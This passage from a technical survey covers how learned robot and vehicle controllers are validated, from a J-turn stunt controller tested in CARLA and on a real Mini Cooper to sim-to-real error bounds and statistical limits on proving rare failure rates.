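In a J-turn, a reversing car spins 180 degrees and drives forwards in the same direction of travel. G-Maneuver, a learned controller for this stunt, had a reported success rate of 90.11%, but its developers had tested it only on dry asphalt and from one starting condition. Chandra Shekar, Arab and Yi (2026) argue in *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers* that a test should vary what training kept fixed and use pass criteria that were not in the training objective.

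The CARLA test consisted of 1,152 trials, one for each combination of six settings. A trial passed if the car turned 180 degrees, give or take 10, and had almost stopped rotating and sliding in the last half-second. Only 195 trials (16.9%) passed. Another 20 completed the turn but ended with the car still rotating or sliding.

| Setting | Values | Trials accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Weather | clear or cloudy; rain; fog | 20.1%; 22.6%; 4.9% |
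| Wait before the stunt | 0.5 s; 2.5 to 6.5 s | 0%; 17.0% to 27.1% |
| Reverse speed at which steering begins | 6; 10; 14; 18 m/s | 15%; 48%; 4%; 1% |
| Heading change at which counter-steering begins | 75°; 90°; 105° | depends on the reverse speed |
| Time of day | day; night | 16.8%; 17.0% |
| Extra driving time after the stunt | 0; 5; 10 s | 16.7% to 17.2% |

Much of the drop from 90.11% to 16.9% came from changes to the controller rather than to road conditions. The testers varied the reverse speed and the heading change, which are the controller's own switching points, so they were no longer testing the same controller. Six of the twelve combinations of these two settings never passed, and those six made up half of all trials.

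The shortest wait, half a second, is also a doubtful test. The car is probably still settling on its suspension after CARLA places it in the scene, which would not happen to a car already on the road. With the best pair of switching points, 54 of 96 trials passed, none of them with the shortest wait. Of the 72 trials with longer waits, 75% passed, which is still below 90% but far above 16.9%.

Weather had a less obvious effect. Rain makes the road much more slippery, yet the controller did slightly better in rain than in clear weather. It did worst in fog, but the car was already rolling at 0.49 m/s when those trials began, so the experiment doesn't show whether the fog or the starting speed was responsible.

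The last two settings were controls that were not expected to affect the results, and they had no effect. The 1,152 trials therefore cover only 192 different conditions, each tested six times. The 16.9% success rate gives every condition in the grid equal weight, so it is not the probability of success on any real road.

The results also depended on the pass criterion. The CARLA trials had a simpler built-in score, based on the heading over the whole run, that allowed an error of 25 degrees. By that score, the best pair of switching points had a success rate of 54.2%. The same pair never passed the stricter criterion, because the car stopped turning too early and only drifted round to 180 degrees after the stunt was over.

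Chandra Shekar and colleagues then used the simulations to choose a low-risk setting for a real Mini Cooper, which made two J-turns in a car park, turning by 179.3 and 170.7 degrees. Two successes are encouraging but prove little, since they are compatible with a failure rate of up to 78% at 95% confidence.

The real runs did expose an error in the simulator. In accepted simulated trials, the peak sideways acceleration averaged 17.0 m/s², compared with 1.6 and 4.9 on the real car. The simulated car rolled by 0.25 degrees, while the real one rolled by 2.6 and 1.9. The real car was slower, which explains some of the difference in acceleration. But a slower car should also roll less, and the real car rolled eight to eleven times more. The researchers suspect that the simulated suspension is too stiff.

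### How a small error in the inputs changes the rate

Even with perfect physics, a failure rate depends on the assumed operating distribution. Take the invented MountainCar controller from the discussion of the cross-entropy method, which fails whenever the starting velocity is above 0.04. If the velocities follow a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.010, it fails 3.2 times in 100,000. Small changes to the distribution have large effects:

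| Mean | Standard deviation | Failures per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.009 | 0.44 |
| 0 | 0.010 | 3.2 |
| 0 | 0.011 | 14 |
| 0 | 0.012 | 43 |
| 0.005 | 0.010 | 23 |

Suppose an engineer estimates the standard deviation from 50 real starts, with a standard error of about 1/√(2 × 50), or 10%. One standard error either way changes the calculated failure rate from 0.44 to 14 in 100,000, a factor of about 31. More simulation cannot reduce this uncertainty. With 5,000 measured starts, the standard error falls to 1%, but an error of that size still changes the failure rate by about 17%. The engineer also assumes that the normal curve holds four standard deviations from the mean, where almost certainly none of the 50 measurements will fall.

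The intersection study allows the same calculation with simulated data. The same controller has a collision rate of 218 per million if the other car is equally likely to come from any direction, but 30 per million if 90% of cars come from the south and the rest are split evenly among the other directions.

O'Kelly and colleagues based their distribution on recorded traffic, but the recordings do not show how people drive around an autonomous car. They argue correctly that their search can still find dangerous situations if the distribution is somewhat wrong, but the estimated probability would then be wrong too. Sinha and colleagues want regulators and industry to standardize the operating conditions for specific tasks, so that everyone calculates failure rates from the same assumptions.

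### From the simulator to hardware

Several studies from 2026 try to bound the difference between simulation and reality, or to make a guarantee that does not depend on it.

*Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap, 2026) presents a method that calculates how far a simple mathematical model can differ from a detailed simulator, then designs a controller that allows for the difference. A small wheeled robot hit obstacles in 44 of 1,000 simulated runs with an earlier version of the method, which ignored randomness in the simulator, and hit none with the new version.

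Sangeerth and colleagues used no hardware, despite their paper's title. They assume that the detailed simulator closely matches reality, that its randomness has a known limit and that small changes in the state have limited effects. Their guarantee, which holds with about 96% probability, covers only the average path, which can clear an obstacle even if half the runs hit it. The bound is also very loose. It allows a position error of about 0.112 per step, although the robot can move at most 0.01 in that time, so the clean record is probably due more to the simulator's typically small errors than to the guarantee.

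Curcio and colleagues, whose statistical verification was described earlier, also tested real machines. They compared two learned cart-pole controllers that had no violations in simulation and almost the same worst-case reward. On the real cart-pole, however, the controller trained with random noise in its observations and actions settled within 58 to 86 steps, while the one trained without it took between 699 and 1,000.

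The quadrotor tests showed a similar gap. A conventional controller performed about as well as the two learned ones in the drone manufacturer's detailed simulator, but it failed on the real drone when a powerful fan was blowing.

Controllers that passed verification sometimes failed even in another simulator. Two quadrotor controllers from the first stage of training, verified over a small range of starting states, did not complete their courses in the manufacturer's simulator. Controllers from the final stage, verified over a much larger range, completed theirs. The researchers conclude that a large verified range is essential for deployment. But the final controllers had also trained for longer, so the larger range may only be a sign of better training.

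#### How many real trials are needed?

Testing on hardware avoids simulator error, but real trials are slow. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), which covers the training and evaluation of robot hands, estimates that measuring one success rate to within ten percentage points takes about 100 real trials. If two controllers' true success rates differ by 18 points and each gets only 20 trials, the worse one still has more than a one-in-ten chance of looking better.

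*Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates* (Chen and Weng, 2026) uses simulators to learn more from each real trial. For every possible failure rate p, the method starts with one unit of imaginary money and bets on the result of each trial. If p is the true rate, the bets are fair, so the money has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 units. The tester rules out any value of p for which it does.

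The simulators help choose the bets, but only real results determine whether the bets win. A poor simulator leads to bad bets and a wider interval, but the guarantee still holds if the real trials are independent and come from the conditions of interest. According to Chen and Weng, some other methods also require the tester to know the size of the simulation gap, and others need matched pairs of real and simulated trials. In tests that included a humanoid and a four-legged robot, Chen and Weng's intervals were about half as wide as those of competing methods, and about a third narrower with 30 real trials or fewer.

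This does not solve the problem of rare failures. After a passing trial, even the largest permitted bet multiplies the money by less than 1/(1 − p). After N passes in a row, the money is therefore below 1/(1 − p)^N, and it can reach 20 only if

(1 − p)^N < 0.05.

By the rule of three, even with a perfect simulator, it takes about 187,000 trials on real hardware without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1.6 in 100,000.

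#### Testing a new controller on old data

Sometimes a developer wants to replace a safe controller that is already running on a machine. In *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, Tangri and Calliess (2026) test the new controller on recordings of the old one, before the new one has acted. They use importance weights to estimate how the new controller would have done. If the new controller would choose an action with probability 0.6 and the old one chose it with probability 0.5, that step has a weight of 0.6/0.5 = 1.2.

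The weights multiply from step to step, so 20 such steps give a weight of 38. The method therefore works best if the new controller is similar to the old one. The old controller must also choose its actions partly at random, because a recording in which the car always pushes right contains no evidence about pushing left.

The developer can repeat this for any number of updates. Tangri and Calliess divide a fixed error budget among the tests, releasing half at first, then a sixth, then a twelfth and so on, so that the total never exceeds the budget. In their experiments, the probability of ever deploying an unsafe controller was at most 10%, however bad the training simulator was.

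The guarantee assumes that the first controller is safe, the weights stay below a known limit, runs are independent, and real conditions do not change. "Safe" means that the average cost is below a limit, so a controller with very rare but serious failures could still qualify. The "real" environments in the experiments were also simulations, different from the ones used for training. The method has not yet been shown to work on a physical machine.

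### Toy tasks or realistic ones?

MountainCar is useful because random testing can quickly measure the true failure rate, which gives testers a known answer to check their estimates against. Random testing soon becomes slow on larger tasks, and even the simple intersection took three weeks on a cluster. Nobody could use it to check an estimate of one failure in 100,000 on a public road.

Critics say simple benchmarks leave out the conditions in which machines fail. *ROBOGATE* (2026) criticizes standard robot benchmarks for this, one of which tests only under normal conditions, and proposes concentrating tests near the boundary between success and failure. O'Kelly and colleagues argue for testing the whole system, including cameras, because faults often arise from interactions between components. MountainCar normally gives its controller the exact position and velocity, so tests on it cannot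 reveal such faults. The comparison of fuzzers also found that the best search method differed between MountainCar and CARLA.

Both arguments are sound, but they concern different uses of MountainCar. It is useful for catching methods that give wrong answers, but a poor basis for choosing a method for another machine. Splitting failed on MountainCar because the failure region was thin and curved. Before trusting splitting on a rocket or ruling it out, an engineer should check whether the rocket's failure region has a similar shape, for instance by seeing whether repeated estimates agree.
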